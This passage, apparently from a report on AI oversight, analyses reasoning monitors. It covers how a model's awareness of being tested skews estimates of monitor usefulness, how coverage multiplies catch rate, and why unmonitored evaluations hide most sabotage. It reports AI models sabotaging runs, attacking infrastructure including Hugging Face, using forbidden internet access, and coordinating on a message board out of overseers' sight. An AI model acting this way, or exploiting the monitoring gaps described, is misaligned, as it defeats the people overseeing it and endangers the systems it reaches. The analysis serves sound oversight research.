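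The effect on monitoring can be large. Suppose a model writes out its plan in 80% of the sabotaged runs it believes are tests and 30% of those it believes are real work. If it believes half of an experiment's sabotaged runs are tests, the experimenters will find a written plan in 55% of the sabotaged runs. A company whose model believes its work is real will find a plan in only 30%, so the experiment will overestimate how useful the trace is for monitoring. If the model writes out its plan less often when it believes it is being tested, the experiment will underestimate the trace's usefulness.

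Discarding every run in which the model mentions a test isn't enough to fix this, because the model may suspect a test without writing so in its reasoning. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that tools for interpreting a model's internal activity indicated that Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model than Mythos 5, did this in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural testing. Such tools can be wrong, but if the figure is even roughly right, many of the remaining runs would still be affected.

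Test awareness can also distort how a company tunes its monitor. In an experiment, "this is only a simulation" is true and can appear in both honest and sabotaged runs, so the tuned monitor may ignore it or treat it as a sign that the run is safe. In real work the statement is false and shows that the model is wrong about what its actions could do, so a monitor used there should probably treat it as a warning.

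OpenAI revised the Astra system card six days after publishing it to clarify some of these limits. In the revised card, OpenAI cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings, and asks readers to consider the results alongside its findings on test awareness and the limits of its monitoring.

### Runs that no monitor reads

None of the monitors discussed in this report had a chance to stop the real attacks. Anthropic ran its hacking exercises without its usual monitoring. AISI learned of its incident from a general security alert about unusual data transfers. OpenAI was already monitoring the reasoning in many of its training runs and in most of its internal coding work, but not in the evaluations that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

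OpenAI states that the reasoning monitor it was using in August would have caught the initial activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Davies and Bearman soften this to "likely". Some caution is sensible because OpenAI had by then used hindsight to improve the monitor's ability to find this type of behaviour, and because it doesn't give the false alarm rate.

The claim also provides little evidence of how much reading the reasoning improves detection, because OpenAI's monitor reads actions too. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its auto-review system, which doesn't see the agent's private reasoning, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each of the runs it tested.

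A monitor's coverage is the share of runs it reads. If sabotage is spread evenly across all runs, then

share of all sabotage caught = coverage × catch rate

A company with limited review time may do better checking every run with a stricter threshold than checking a few runs with a sensitive one. In an invented example, 100 of 100,000 runs contain sabotage, and the reviewers can handle about 100 false flags.

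| | Narrow coverage | Full coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Runs read | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| False alarm rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| Honest runs flagged | about 100 | about 100 |
| Catch rate | 70% | 40% |
| Sabotaged runs caught | 7 | 40 |

Sabotage is unlikely to be spread evenly across runs. If 90 of the 100 sabotaged runs were in 5,000 evaluations that nobody monitored, a perfect monitor on the other 95,000 runs would catch only 10. OpenAI's findings suggest that such clustering is realistic. The rate at which a model compromised infrastructure during the hacking evaluation could fall by a factor of more than 100 when OpenAI added the system prompt and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT. A company that monitored only its finished products would be reading the runs with the least misbehaviour.

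Difficult tasks also deserve priority. The evaluation's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and tasks from this group made up 93% of those that agents discussed on their message board. Agents with more time to reason were more likely to join in.

Davies and Bearman do not include coverage among their five conditions for useful monitoring, though they note that outside testers have found weaknesses in coverage. A developer could therefore publish excellent uplift figures while leaving its riskiest runs unmonitored.

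The companies have since widened their coverage. OpenAI now requires reasoning monitoring for all training and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For Astra-class models, the requirement covers all tool use. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes running automated monitors over transcripts from its recent internal evaluations of unreleased models.

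Reading every run helps only if people act on the alerts. An OpenAI team noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May, more than six weeks before the breach. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert that responders traced to the hacking evaluation, but the on-call staff advised them that they didn't need to stop the evaluation. For its most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, a false alarm that takes an hour to resolve interrupts legitimate work, so a low false alarm rate matters even more as coverage grows.
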